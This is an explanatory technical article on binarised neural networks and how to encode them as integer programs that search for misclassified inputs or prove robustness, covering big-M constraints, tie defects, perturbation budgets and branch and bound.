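# Searching for inputs that make a trained binarised neural network fail, using integer programming

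## Binarised networks, failures and integer programs

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and hidden activations take only two values, usually −1 and +1. Each of these numbers can be stored in one bit, instead of the 32 that ordinary networks typically use. This is the extreme case of quantisation, which means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for training BNNs, mainly so that they could run on low-power hardware. Binarisation also helps with finding a network's mistakes. Because every hidden neuron is either at +1 or at −1, a set of linear inequalities over integer variables can describe the trained network exactly. Integer programming software can then search for an input that the network gets wrong, or prove that a given region of inputs contains none.

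### What a BNN computes

Networks that read handwritten digits are usually tested on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is a list of 784 numbers. Ertörer and Ünsalan (2025), in *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA*, built a typical small binarised network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and ten outputs, one per digit.

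Each hidden layer takes in a list of numbers x and puts out a list of −1s and +1s. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, break the work into these steps:

1. Neuron i computes a weighted sum, its pre-activation: aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. Each weight wᵢⱼ is −1 or +1, and the bias bᵢ is a constant.
2. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the sum: zᵢ = αᵢ(aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + γᵢ. Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the pre-activation during training, and training also sets αᵢ and γᵢ.
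3. The sign function produces the neuron's output: +1 if zᵢ ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise.

The output layer also computes weighted sums but doesn't apply the sign function to them. Each sum is the score for one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Ertörer and Ünsalan kept these scores as floating-point numbers because reducing them to one bit would have lowered accuracy.

Batch normalisation adds four real numbers to every neuron, but they are fixed once training ends, so steps 2 and 3 then just compare the pre-activation with a fixed threshold. If αᵢ is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when aᵢ ≥ μᵢ − σᵢγᵢ/αᵢ. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, bias −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is about −1.77. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 can only be −2.5, −0.5 or 1.5, so the neuron outputs −1 when x₁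 = −1 and x₂ = +1, and +1 otherwise.

The first layer is a partial exception, because pixels are not binary. An MNIST pixel has 256 possible grey levels, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

### Why small devices use them

The product of two numbers that are each −1 or +1 is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If m of a neuron's n inputs match their weights, the weighted sum (before the bias) is 2m − n, so a chip can compute it by counting matches instead of multiplying. Courbariaux and colleagues report that a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes about 200 slices of a reconfigurable chip, while a one-bit matching gate takes one, and that binarisation reduces memory use by a factor of 32. In *PiC-BNN*, Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) measured a chip that classifies 560,000 MNIST images a second on 0.8 milliwatts, with 95.2% accuracy.

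The accuracy lost to binarisation depends heavily on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. With three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, Courbariaux and colleagues reached an MNIST error of 0.96%, against 0.94% for an unbinarised network. Ertörer and Ünsalan's much smaller network reached 87.97% accuracy, against 99.31% for a conventional image network. That comparison exaggerates the loss from binarising, since the conventional network also had convolutional layers, which suit images. On ImageNet, a far harder collection of photographs, *SURGE* (2026) reports 62.0% accuracy for a binarised version of the standard ResNet-18 and acknowledges that BNNs in general still trail full-precision networks.

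### Training with a substitute gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This does not work with the sign function, which is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so no information about the error passes back through it.

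Courbariaux and colleagues got round the problem with a surrogate gradient. The network uses the true sign function on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the program replaces it with a function that is a straight line between −1 and +1 and flat outside. If q = sign(r) and g is the gradient of the error with respect to q, the program uses g as the gradient with respect to r when |r| ≤ 1, and zero otherwise. It also keeps a real-valued copy of every weight, because many tiny updates have to add up before a weight flips from −1 to +1. *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) notes that the real-valued copies are discarded after training and only the binarised weights are kept.

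A decade later, people still train BNNs this way, and *SURGE* is one of many attempts to fix the mismatch between the surrogate and the real function. But the surrogate is used only in training. The finished network contains only the sign function, so anyone who uses surrogate gradients to look for failures is following the slope of a function that the network does not compute.

### A function made of flat pieces

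The trained network's output is a piecewise constant function of its input. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, outputting +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Together, these boundaries cut the space into cells. The first-layer outputs are constant within each cell, and later layers receive only those outputs, so the network's scores can change only at a boundary.

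Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, analyse a case where this structure makes the search easy. They fill a rectangular patch of an image with a single shade c and ask whether any shade changes the prediction. Every first-layer pre-activation is then a straight-line function of c, so it changes sign at most once as c varies. A first layer of N neurons therefore produces at most N breakpoints, the values of c where a sign changes, and the deeper layers add none. Testing one shade from each interval between breakpoints is enough to cover all shades.

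The shortcut no longer works when the pixels vary independently. A first layer of 100 neurons can divide the 784-dimensional input space into as many as 2¹⁰⁰ cells. Goyal and Dutta prove that deciding whether some input produces a chosen output is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Their proof uses neurons as logic gates. For inputs of ±1, sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2) is −1 only when all three inputs are −1, which makes it an OR gate. A BNN can therefore encode any logical formula, and finding the right input for it is as hard as satisfying the formula. This result concerns the worst case. Networks are not trained to encode hard formulas, and many real instances are much easier.

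### What counts as a failure

A failure-inducing input is one that the network puts in the wrong class. This is hard to check for most inputs, because only a tiny fraction of the possible 784-pixel images have been labelled, and most of the possible images are static with no right label. Most studies therefore start from a reference input, a labelled example that the network classifies correctly, and assume that a small enough change doesn't change the true label. They then count any allowed input near the reference as a failure if the network puts it in a different class.

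The assumption holds only while the changes stay small. Allow enough of them and a 3 really does become an 8, at which point the "failure" is the network being right. So every search comes with a perturbation budget ε, the largest permitted change to the reference input, and the meaning of ε depends on how one measures change:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, no single pixel may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, use budgets as small as 0.005, a little over one grey level per pixel.
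- Under an ℓ1 budget, the changes summed over all pixels may not exceed ε. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, mostly use this one. A budget of 1 pays for turning one pixel from black to white, or for 255 changes of a single grey level spread around the image.
- A bit-flip budget suits inputs that are themselves binary: at most ε bits may differ from the reference. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, define robustness this way. On a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, a budget of three flips already allows about 80 million different images.

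Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. For one network with three hidden layers, Kim and Luedtke could rule out failures up to an average budget of 7.35 in the ℓ1 norm and 0.032 in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ budget applies to each of the 784 pixels separately, so it permits a total change of about 25.

Let f_t(x′) be the score of class t on a perturbed input x′, and let y be the correct class. The margin of a wrong class t is f_t(x′) − f_y(x′), and a positive margin means a misprediction. Ties do not count, because Khalil and colleagues and Kim and Luedtke both require a margin strictly above zero. The search maximises this margin without exceeding the budget.

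A targeted search chooses in advance which wrong class the network should output, while an untargeted search accepts any wrong class. Khalil and colleagues targeted the class with the second-highest score on the reference input, a sensible guess at where the network is weakest. The difference matters most when a search finds nothing, because with ten digits an exhaustive targeted search rules out only one wrong class and leaves the other eight unchecked. A reference input is verified at ε only when no wrong class can reach a positive margin anywhere within the budget.

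### Integer programming in brief

An integer program is the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints, where the variables must be whole numbers. If only some of the variables must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The search for failures can be written in this form. Each hidden neuron gets a variable h, equal to 1 when the neuron outputs +1 and 0 when it outputs −1. Linear inequalities link each h to its neuron's pre-activation, and the function to maximise is the margin.

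An invented example with two neurons shows how a solver works. Suppose the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 1.2, and the budget and the weights together impose 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 3. The solver must determine whether the margin can be positive.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets each h take any value from 0 to 1. This is called the linear relaxation, and fast algorithms exist for solving it. One optimal solution is h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, with a margin of 0.3. No real input produces this solution, because a neuron cannot be half on. However, the relaxation allows every solution that the original problem allows, so 0.3 is an upper bound on the true maximum.

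Next the solver branches. It picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two so that neither part allows the fractional solution, as *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes. With h₂ = 0, the relaxation gives h₁ = 1 and a margin of −0.2. Both variables are whole numbers, so this is a valid solution and becomes the incumbent, the best one found so far. With h₂ = 1, the relaxation gives h₁ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.3 again, so the solver splits once more. Setting h₁ = 0 gives a margin of −0.2, and setting h₁ = 1 violates the constraint. No subproblems remain, so the largest possible margin is −0.2 and there is no failure.

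That took five linear programs to settle four combinations, which is worse than trying them all. The method, called branch and bound, is useful on bigger problems, where the solver can discard a whole part of the search once its bound is no better than the incumbent. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons have 2²⁰⁰ combinations of outputs, and a good bound can rule out an enormous number of them at once. Throughout the run, the solver tracks the incumbent and the best bound over everything unexplored. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the gap between them as a measure of how far the incumbent may still be from the optimum.

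### How a search can end

By default, a solver stops when the gap closes or it reaches the time limit. A search for failures can often stop sooner, because only the sign of the largest margin matters. If the incumbent's margin rises above zero, the solver has found a failure, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. If the bound falls to zero or below, no failure exists within the budget and the reference input is verified. This proof covers only that reference input at that budget, so a different image of the same digit needs its own search.

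In the remaining case, time runs out while the incumbent's margin is still zero or negative and the bound is still positive, so the search has neither found a failure nor ruled one out. Kim and Luedtke gave each search an hour. Of 445 searches, their basic integer program left 69 unsettled and their strongest version left 14. They had deliberately picked budgets close to the limit of what the methods could verify, so randomly chosen budgets would probably include more easy cases. Narodytska and colleagues, who used a logic solver instead of integer programming, either found a failure or proved there was none for up to 95% of the images they tried on a five-layer network.

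When Kim and Luedtke look for the largest budget ε at which an input is safe, they treat a search that ends without a proof as "not verified" and try a smaller ε. The budget they report is therefore a lower bound on the largest safe budget, and the nearest actual failure may lie well beyond it.

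## Writing the trained network as an integer program

The two-neuron example took its margin and constraint as given, but for a real network, a script has to produce them from the trained weights. Most of this translation is routine, because a forward pass consists almost entirely of weighted sums. The sign function is awkward to encode, as are a few details that, if handled carelessly, let the solver report failures that the network doesn't have.

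### Copying the forward pass

The program of Khalil and colleagues reproduces a forward pass layer by layer, but leaves the input free to vary. It has three kinds of variables:

- pⱼ is the change to input j, so the network receives xⱼ + pⱼ. It can take any real value within the budget.
- aₗᵢ is the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l.
- hₗᵢ is 1 if that neuron outputs +1, and 0 if it outputs −1. Only these variables have to be whole numbers.

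The reference input x and the weights w are constants. The script then writes down the following:

1. For the first hidden layer, a₁ᵢ = Σⱼ w₁ᵢⱼ(xⱼ + pⱼ).
2. For every later layer, including the output layer, aₗᵢ = Σⱼ wₗᵢⱼ(2hₗ₋₁,ⱼ − 1). The expression 2h − 1 turns 0 and 1 back into −1 and +1.
3. For every hidden neuron, aₗᵢ ≤ Uₗᵢ·hₗᵢ and aₗᵢ ≥ Lₗᵢ·(1 − hₗᵢ). Here Lₗᵢ and Uₗᵢ are lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation.
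4. For the budget, −ε ≤ pⱼ ≤ ε, and also 0 ≤ xⱼ + pⱼ ≤ 1, so that every pixel stays a valid shade.
5. The objective is to maximise the margin of the target class.

The inequalities in step 3 encode the sign function. They are big-M constraints, which use a large constant to switch an inequality on or off. For example, a second-layer neuron with 100 inputs of ±1 has L = −100 and U = 100. If h = 1, the inequalities become a ≤ 100, which always holds, and a ≥ 0. If h = 0, they become a ≤ 0 and a ≥ −100, and the second always holds. The solver can therefore set h to 1 only if the pre-activation is at least zero, and to 0 only if it is at most zero.

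For the first layer, the script can calculate tighter bounds from x and ε. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.005, the pre-activation can move by at most 3.92 from its value on the reference input. If that value is 10, then L = 6.08. Setting h = 0 would require the pre-activation to be at most zero, which is impossible, so the neuron stays at +1 throughout the search. Good bounds matter elsewhere too, because the big-M approach is sensitive to the size of the constant, as Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*.

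For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program has 784 perturbation variables, 200 binary variables, 202 equations for the pre-activations and the two scores in the margin, and 400 big-M inequalities. Khalil and colleagues point out that the perturbation p is the only real decision. Once p is fixed, it determines the first-layer sums, then the first-layer outputs, and so on up to the scores, except when a pre-activation is exactly zero.

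### Folding batch normalisation into a threshold

The five steps leave out batch normalisation, which sits between the weighted sum and the sign function. One option is to add it as another equation for each neuron, as Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) do in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* with σz = αa − αμ + σγ. The equation is linear because α, μ, σ and γ are constants after training. The big-M constraints then apply to z instead of a.

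This works, but it gives every neuron an extra real-valued variable whose only purpose is a comparison with zero. The alternative is to compare the pre-activation directly with the threshold τ = μ − σγ/α. When α is positive, the test is a ≥ τ, as before. The other two cases need separate treatment:

- If α < 0, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when a ≤ τ, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it.
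- If α = 0, the pre-activation has no effect, and the sign of γ settles the output for good.

The reversal is easy to get wrong. If training had flipped the signs of both α and γ in the two-input neuron from Narodytska and colleagues, the threshold would still be about −1.77. But every z would change sign, so the neuron would output +1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1.

Narodytska and colleagues also round the threshold. Once the bias of −0.5 moves to the other side, x₁ − x₂, which is always a whole number, is compared with −1.27. For the original neuron, x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 means the same as x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, so rounding up is safe. For the reversed neuron, x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1.27 means the same as x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2, so the script should round down. Narodytska and colleagues do round down when α is negative, but they reuse the "at least" inequality from the positive case, which looks like a slip. Taken literally,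 their rule would be x₁ − x₂ ≥ −2, which holds for every input, so the encoded neuron would be wrong on three of its four inputs.

Chip designers also fold batch normalisation into a threshold, because this saves hardware. In *FINN* (2016), a framework for running BNNs on reconfigurable chips, the threshold comparison needs 6 lookup tables, while batch normalisation followed by the sign function needs 40, plus 55 one-bit registers and two arithmetic blocks. When a neuron's comparison would point the opposite way from the others, *FINN* flips the signs of the neuron's weights so that all neurons can use the same kind of comparison. This also simplifies an integer program, since negating the weights and the threshold turns a ≤ τ into −a ≥ −τ. *Sparsifying Binary Networks* (2022) instead leaves the weights unchanged and stores the direction of each comparison with its threshold.

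A network trained without explicit biases can still have thresholds that the integer program must encode. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), the hidden layers of one comparison network have no explicit biases, but batch normalisation gives each hidden neuron a real-valued threshold. Sometimes that threshold lies outside the range of the weighted sum. The neuron's output then never changes, so the script can replace its binary variable with a constant.

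### The defect at ties

Khalil and colleagues define sign(0) as +1, but their big-M constraints do not enforce this. When a = 0, the constraints a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h) become 0 ≤ U and 0 ≥ 0 if h = 1, and 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≥ L if h = 0. All four inequalities hold whenever L ≤ 0 ≤ U, so the program also allows an output of −1.

The program can report a false failure even for a network with one hidden neuron. The neuron's two weights are both +1, the reference input is (+1, −1), and the network predicts class A if the neuron outputs +1 and class B otherwise. The pre-activation is zero, so the neuron outputs +1 and the network predicts A. If the budget is zero, the input can't change, but the program can still set h = 0, select class B and report a failure.

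The program allows all of the network's possible behaviour, plus some that the network can't produce. If no solution to the program has a positive margin, the network has no failure within the budget, so a proof that the reference input is safe remains valid. However, a reported failure may be false, because it may depend on behaviour the network can't produce.

Ties are common in hidden layers that have an even number of inputs and no bias or batch normalisation. If a neuron had 100 inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum would be exactly zero about 8% of the time. Batch normalisation prevents most ties in the deeper layers, because a real-valued threshold is rarely a whole number. It doesn't help in the first layer of this program, where the pixels vary continuously and a sum can equal its threshold exactly. Solvers will often return such ties, because linear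 programs have optimal solutions at the corners of the allowed region, where constraints hold with equality.

Other encodings also allow either output when a neuron's pre-activation is zero. Lazarus and Kochenderfer use a binary variable that is 1 when the neuron outputs −1. Yang and colleagues require the output s and pre-activation a to satisfy s² = 1 and s·a ≥ 0. The ambiguity matters less for Yang and colleagues, because they use these conditions to certify that an input is safe, and extra solutions can only make a certificate harder to obtain.

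One repair is to require a ≤ −δ whenever h = 0, for some small δ. If δ is too small, it is lost in the solver's rounding error. If it is too large, it rules out real inputs whose pre-activations fall between −δ and zero, and the program may then wrongly prove an input safe. A false proof is worse than a false failure, because running the network on a reported input will expose only the false failure.

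### Thresholds between attainable values

Kim and Luedtke avoid guessing δ by using the fact that a pre-activation can take only certain values. They allow weights of −1, 0 or +1 and write each neuron's inputs as 0s and 1s, so a neuron with bias b outputs +1 exactly when

2Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ ≥ Σⱼ wⱼ − b.

In every hidden layer after the first, the left side is an even whole number. Kim and Luedtke therefore place a threshold R at the odd number between the largest even value that fails this test and the smallest that passes it:

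R = 2⌈(Σⱼ wⱼ − b)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The neuron outputs +1 when the left side is at least R + 1, and −1 when it is at most R − 1. Nothing can fall in between, so the program can exclude the gap without excluding any real input. If h′ is the binary variable for the neuron's own output, the two big-M constraints are

- 2Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ ≥ (R − LB + 1)h′ + LB
- 2Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ ≤ (UB − R + 1)h′ + R − 1

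where LB is minus twice the number of −1 weights and UB is twice the number of +1 weights. With h′ = 1, the left side must lie between R + 1 and UB. With h′ = 0, it must lie between LB and R − 1.

For the neuron in the tie example, both weights are +1 and the bias is zero, so R = 1. The reference input (+1, −1) becomes (1, 0). The left side is then 2, which equals R + 1, so h′ must be 1 and the false failure disappears. Kim and Luedtke assume whole-number biases, but the rounding in R also works for the real-valued thresholds that batch normalisation produces.

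The first layer's inputs are pixels, and if they could take any value between 0 and 1, the weighted sum would have no gaps in which to put a threshold. Kim and Luedtke therefore restrict each pixel xⱼ to multiples of 1/q, with q = 255 for MNIST. They add an integer variable yⱼ between 0 and 255, the pixel's grey level, and require yⱼ = 255xⱼ. The left side then moves in steps of 2/255, and R is halfway between two attainable values, 1/255 from each.

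Restricting the pixels also means that an ordinary image file can store any failure the solver finds. In the program of Khalil and colleagues, a budget of 0.005 allows any change of up to 1.275 grey levels, such as 0.8. Rounding that change to a whole grey level may undo the failure. On the grid, the same budget allows only changes of −1, 0 and +1.

The grid adds 784 whole-number variables. A proof that no failure exists on the grid is also weaker than a proof for continuous pixel values, because a failure could still exist between grid points. A network that reads a sensor with much finer resolution than 256 levels needs a finer grid or a method that accepts continuous inputs, such as that of Yang and colleagues.

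### Choosing among the wrong classes

Step 5 needs a target class, and each MNIST image has nine incorrect classes that could be the target. The simplest way to cover them all is to solve nine programs that differ only in their objective.

Kim and Luedtke combine the nine into a single program that also chooses the class. For each wrong class t they add a binary variable zₜ, and they require Σₜ zₜ = 1 so that the solver selects exactly one. If y is the correct class and hᵢ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the margin of class t is

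Σᵢ (wₜᵢ − w_yᵢ)(2hᵢ − 1) + bₜ − b_y.

Multiplying each margin by its zₜ and adding up the results leaves only the margin of the selected class. Unfortunately this creates products of two variables, zₜhᵢ, and a linear program can't contain those. Kim and Luedtke replace each product with a new binary variable vₜᵢ and add two sets of constraints:

- vₜᵢ ≤ zₜ for every class t and neuron i
- Σₜ vₜᵢ = hᵢ for every neuron i

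If class t is not selected, zₜ = 0 and the first constraint forces vₜᵢ to zero. Only the selected class is then left in the sum, so the second constraint makes its vₜᵢ equal to hᵢ. In both cases vₜᵢ = zₜhᵢ, as intended. The objective is now linear:

maximise Σₜ Σᵢ 2(wₜᵢ − w_yᵢ)vₜᵢ + Σₜ (bₜ − b_y − Σᵢ(wₜᵢ − w_yᵢ))zₜ.

The formula printed in the paper labels the weights and biases with the index of the last hidden layer, but they should be those of the output layer.

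With ten classes and 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, the single program adds 909 binary variables, but it contains the rest of the network once instead of nine times. Kim and Luedtke solved it faster than the nine separate programs on every network they tried. It also returns the class with the largest margin, which shows what the network mistakes the image for.

An integer program can also omit the objective. Lazarus and Kochenderfer constrain the output to violate the desired property and use the solver to find any input that satisfies the constraints. Solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so a constraint can't require a margin greater than zero, and requiring a margin of at least zero would count tied scores as failures. If the output biases are whole numbers, the margin is too, so the constraint can require a margin of at least 1. If they are real-valued, it is easier to maximise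 the margin and check its sign.

### Writing the budget

When the budget changes, only the constraints on the input change. In the table, xⱼ is the reference value of input j, xⱼ′ is its new value, and uⱼ is an extra variable for the size of the change.

| Budget | Constraints | Resulting program |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | xⱼ − ε ≤ xⱼ′ ≤ xⱼ + ε for every j | linear |
| ℓ1 | uⱼ ≥ xⱼ′ − xⱼ and uⱼ ≥ xⱼ − xⱼ′ for every j; Σⱼ uⱼ ≤ ε | linear |
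| ℓ2 | the same bounds on uⱼ; Σⱼ uⱼ² ≤ ε² | convex quadratic |
| k bit flips, inputs 0 or 1 | Σ xⱼ′ over inputs that were 0, plus Σ (1 − xⱼ′) over inputs that were 1, is at most k | linear |

An ℓ∞ budget is the simplest, since it only narrows the range of each pixel. An ℓ1 budget involves absolute values, which are not linear, so the formulation uses two linear inequalities that together force uⱼ to be at least |xⱼ′ − xⱼ|. If the solver sets uⱼ higher than necessary, it only uses up more of the budget. For 784 pixels, this requires 784 variables and 1,569 inequalities.

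The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, so its budget contains squares and the solver must handle a quadratic constraint. Kim and Luedtke use uⱼ instead of writing Σⱼ (xⱼ′ − xⱼ)² ≤ ε² directly because the version with uⱼ performed better in preliminary tests.

The bit-flip constraint limits how many inputs can differ from the reference. For inputs of 0 and 1, a limit of k flips is the same as an ℓ1 budget of k. In a supplementary experiment, Kim and Luedtke turn each MNIST pixel black or white and allow ℓ1 budgets of 1 to 5. Lazarus and Kochenderfer also convert pixels to black and white, but they treat the conversion as part of the network and give the original grey image an ℓ∞ budget rather than limiting the number of flips. With a budget of 0.1, any number of pixels can flip, but only those within 0.1 of the cut-off between black and white.

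Other restrictions are just as easy to add. Setting pⱼ = 0 outside a small patch confines the changes to that patch. To find the nearest failure, one can minimise Σⱼ uⱼ instead of capping it, and require a positive margin. Narodytska and colleagues look for a single perturbation that makes the network fail on many images, by making one copy of the network for each image and applying the same perturbation in every copy. They work with logical formulas, but the same construction is possible in an integer program, which then needs a full set of neuron variables for every image.

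### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with five inputs of ±1 and three hidden neurons, with no biases or batch normalisation. The neurons have these weights:

- neuron 1: (+, +, +, +, +)
- neuron 2: (+, +, +, −, −)
- neuron 3: (+, −, +, −, +)

The network predicts class A if most of the hidden neurons output +1, and class B otherwise. The output layer implements this rule with weights (+, +, +) for class A and (−, −, −) for class B. The margin of class B is 6 − 4(h₁ + h₂ + h₃), which is −6, −2, 2 or 6 when three, two, one or none of the neurons output +1. A sum of five ±1 terms is always odd, so no pre-activation can be zero and ties don't arise.

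Let the reference input be (+, +, +, +, +), which the network puts in class A. With a budget of one flip there are only five candidates:

| Input flipped | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Neurons at +1 | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Flipping input 1 or input 3 makes the network predict class B. If the right answer is still A, these are failures. Flipping input 4 instead moves neurons 2 and 3 further from their thresholds.

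So take the result of that flip, (+, +, +, −, +), as a new reference input. All three pre-activations are now 3. Let fⱼ be 1 if the solver flips input j and 0 if it doesn't. Flipping an input changes its contribution to a sum by 2, so the whole program is:

- maximise 6 − 4(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)
- a₁ = 3 − 2f₁ − 2f₂ − 2f₃ + 2f₄ − 2f₅
- a₂ = 3 − 2f₁ − 2f₂ − 2f₃ − 2f₄ + 2f₅
- a₃ = 3 − 2f₁ + 2f₂ − 2f₃ − 2f₄ − 2f₅
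- aᵢ ≥ 6hᵢ − 5 and aᵢ ≤ 6hᵢ − 1 for each neuron
- f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅ ≤ k
- every fⱼ and hᵢ is 0 or 1

The big-M constraints exclude values of aᵢ strictly between −1 and 1, as in Kim and Luedtke. They require aᵢ to be between 1 and 5 when hᵢ = 1, and between −5 and −1 when hᵢ = 0.

For k = 1, no pre-activation can fall below 1. The constraint aᵢ ≤ 6hᵢ − 1 then requires hᵢ to be at least 1/3, and since hᵢ is a whole number it must be 1. All three neurons stay at +1, the largest margin is −6, and the reference input is verified for one flip.

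For k = 2, the solver can set f₁ = f₃ = 1. All three pre-activations drop to −1, every neuron outputs −1, and the margin is 6, the largest possible. Other pairs also cause failure. A neuron changes its output only if both flips lower its pre-activation. Checking all ten pairs shows that the seven that include input 1 or input 3, the two inputs with positive weights in every neuron, push at least two neurons to −1. The other three pairs, (2, 4), (2, 5) and (4, 5), each change just one neuron, so the network still predicts class A.

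Seven of the ten pairs fail, but each search returns only one of them. The solver returns (1, 3) if it runs until it has found the largest margin, but may return a different pair if it stops at the first positive margin. To find another failure after (1, 3), one can add the constraint f₁ + f₃ ≤ 1, which rules out only (1, 3), and solve again. After seven such rounds, the eighth search would prove that no failures remain.

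### Decoding the solution and replaying it

The last step is to turn the numbers the solver returns back into an input and run the network on it. In the five-input example, flipping inputs 1 and 3 of (+, +, +, −, +) gives (−, +, −, −, +). For an image, the script rounds each yⱼ to the nearest whole number and saves the result as grey levels. If the program used continuous pixels, the script must also round those to grey levels and check that the image is still within the budget. The failure is confirmed only if the network's prediction for the rounded image is wrong.

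This check is necessary even when every constraint is correct, because solvers calculate with limited precision. Gurobi, the solver that both Khalil and colleagues and Kim and Luedtke used, by default accepts any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. Big-M constraints magnify this error. Suppose a first-layer neuron has U = 784 and the solver returns h = 0.00001. The constraint a ≤ U·h then allows a pre-activation of up to 0.00784, about two grey levels above zero, so the solver can count the neuron as −1 when the real neuron outputs +1. With U = 10, the constraint allows at most 0.0001, well below one grey level, which is another reason to calculate tight bounds.

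Placing thresholds between attainable values protects well against this kind of error in the deeper layers, where neighbouring values are 2 apart and the error is around 0.001. It protects much less in the first layer. For 784 pixels with nonzero weights and a small bias, the coefficient of h′ in Kim and Luedtke's upper constraint is about 784, so the error is about 0.0078, almost exactly the distance between neighbouring values.

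The replay should use the deployed network, meaning the version that runs on the actual device, and not the copy from which the script built the constraints. The two can differ in several small ways:

- **Output at zero.** Khalil and colleagues treat a pre-activation of exactly zero as +1. *Self-Binarizing Networks* (2019) uses a strict inequality, under which zero gives −1.
- **Rounded thresholds.** The simplified batch normalisation in *Self-Binarizing Networks* gives up some numerical precision. It had no negative effect on performance there, but a failure-inducing input often sits right next to a threshold, where a small shift can change the prediction.
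- **Input scaling.** Khalil and colleagues feed pixels between 0 and 1 into the first layer, while Kim and Luedtke's formula first stretches them to run from −1 to +1.

If the deployed network classifies the candidate correctly, the candidate is a false failure. This doesn't verify the reference input, since a real failure may exist elsewhere within the budget. To find the cause, one can compare the hidden outputs in the replay with the solver's values of h and look for the first neuron where they disagree. If its pre-activation is exactly zero, the constraints have the tie defect. If it is very close to zero, the solver's tolerance is the likely cause, and tighter bounds or a stricter tolerance may fix it. A large discrepancy suggests an error in the translation, such as a comparison that should have been reversed.

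A proof that an input is safe cannot be checked by such a replay, because there is no single input to run. Yang and colleagues warn that floating-point errors typically compromise branch and bound in MILP solvers. Lazarus and Kochenderfer caution that even verified networks may be unsafe if they have floating-point parameters.

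## How the solver searches, and why it slows down

Branch and bound is fast only when the bound from the linear relaxation is close to the true maximum, and on binarised networks it is usually far above it. A big-M constraint forces a neuron to be fully on or fully off only if its variable h is a whole number. The relaxation drops that requirement, so neurons can be partly on, and the solver has to branch on many of them before the bound becomes useful.

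### Half-active neurons

The five-input network shows the effect on a small scale. Its output combines the votes of three hidden neurons, and the margin of the wrong class is 6 − 4(h₁ + h₂ + h₃). At the reference input (+, +, +, −, +), all three pre-activations are 3. A single flip cannot change any neuron's output, so the true largest margin with a budget of one flip is −6.

Suppose the script uses bounds of −5 and 5 on every pre-activation, which hold for any input. The constraint that should keep a neuron on is then aᵢ ≤ 6hᵢ − 1. Flipping input 1 lowers all three pre-activations to 1, and the constraint becomes hᵢ ≥ 1/3. The relaxation can therefore set each neuron to 1/3, which makes their sum 1 and gives a bound on the margin of 6 − 4 = +2. Because this bound is positive, it proves nothing. Even with a budget of zero, each h could drop to 2/3, and the bound would be −2 instead of −6.

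So the solver branches on h₁. Setting h₁ = 0 requires a₁ ≤ −1, which one flip can't achieve, so that branch has no solutions. With h₁ = 1, the other two neurons can still fall to 1/3 each, which gives an upper bound of −2/3. Because this bound is negative, three linear programs are enough to verify the reference input. Finding the exact maximum of −6 would take four more, two for each remaining neuron.

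Better constants make the branching unnecessary. One flip changes a pre-activation by at most 2, so every pre-activation stays positive, between 1 and 5. The script can therefore replace every h with 1, and the first linear program returns −6.

Wide layers make the problem much worse. Suppose a neuron has no bias and 100 inputs of ±1, each written as 2h − 1 with h binary. If the relaxation sets every h to one half, each input becomes zero, and so does the pre-activation. The constraints of Kim and Luedtke then allow the neuron any output from about 0.02 to 1. So once every h in one layer is one half, the next layer's outputs can take almost any value between 0 and 1, and the relaxation can use whichever values give the largest margin.

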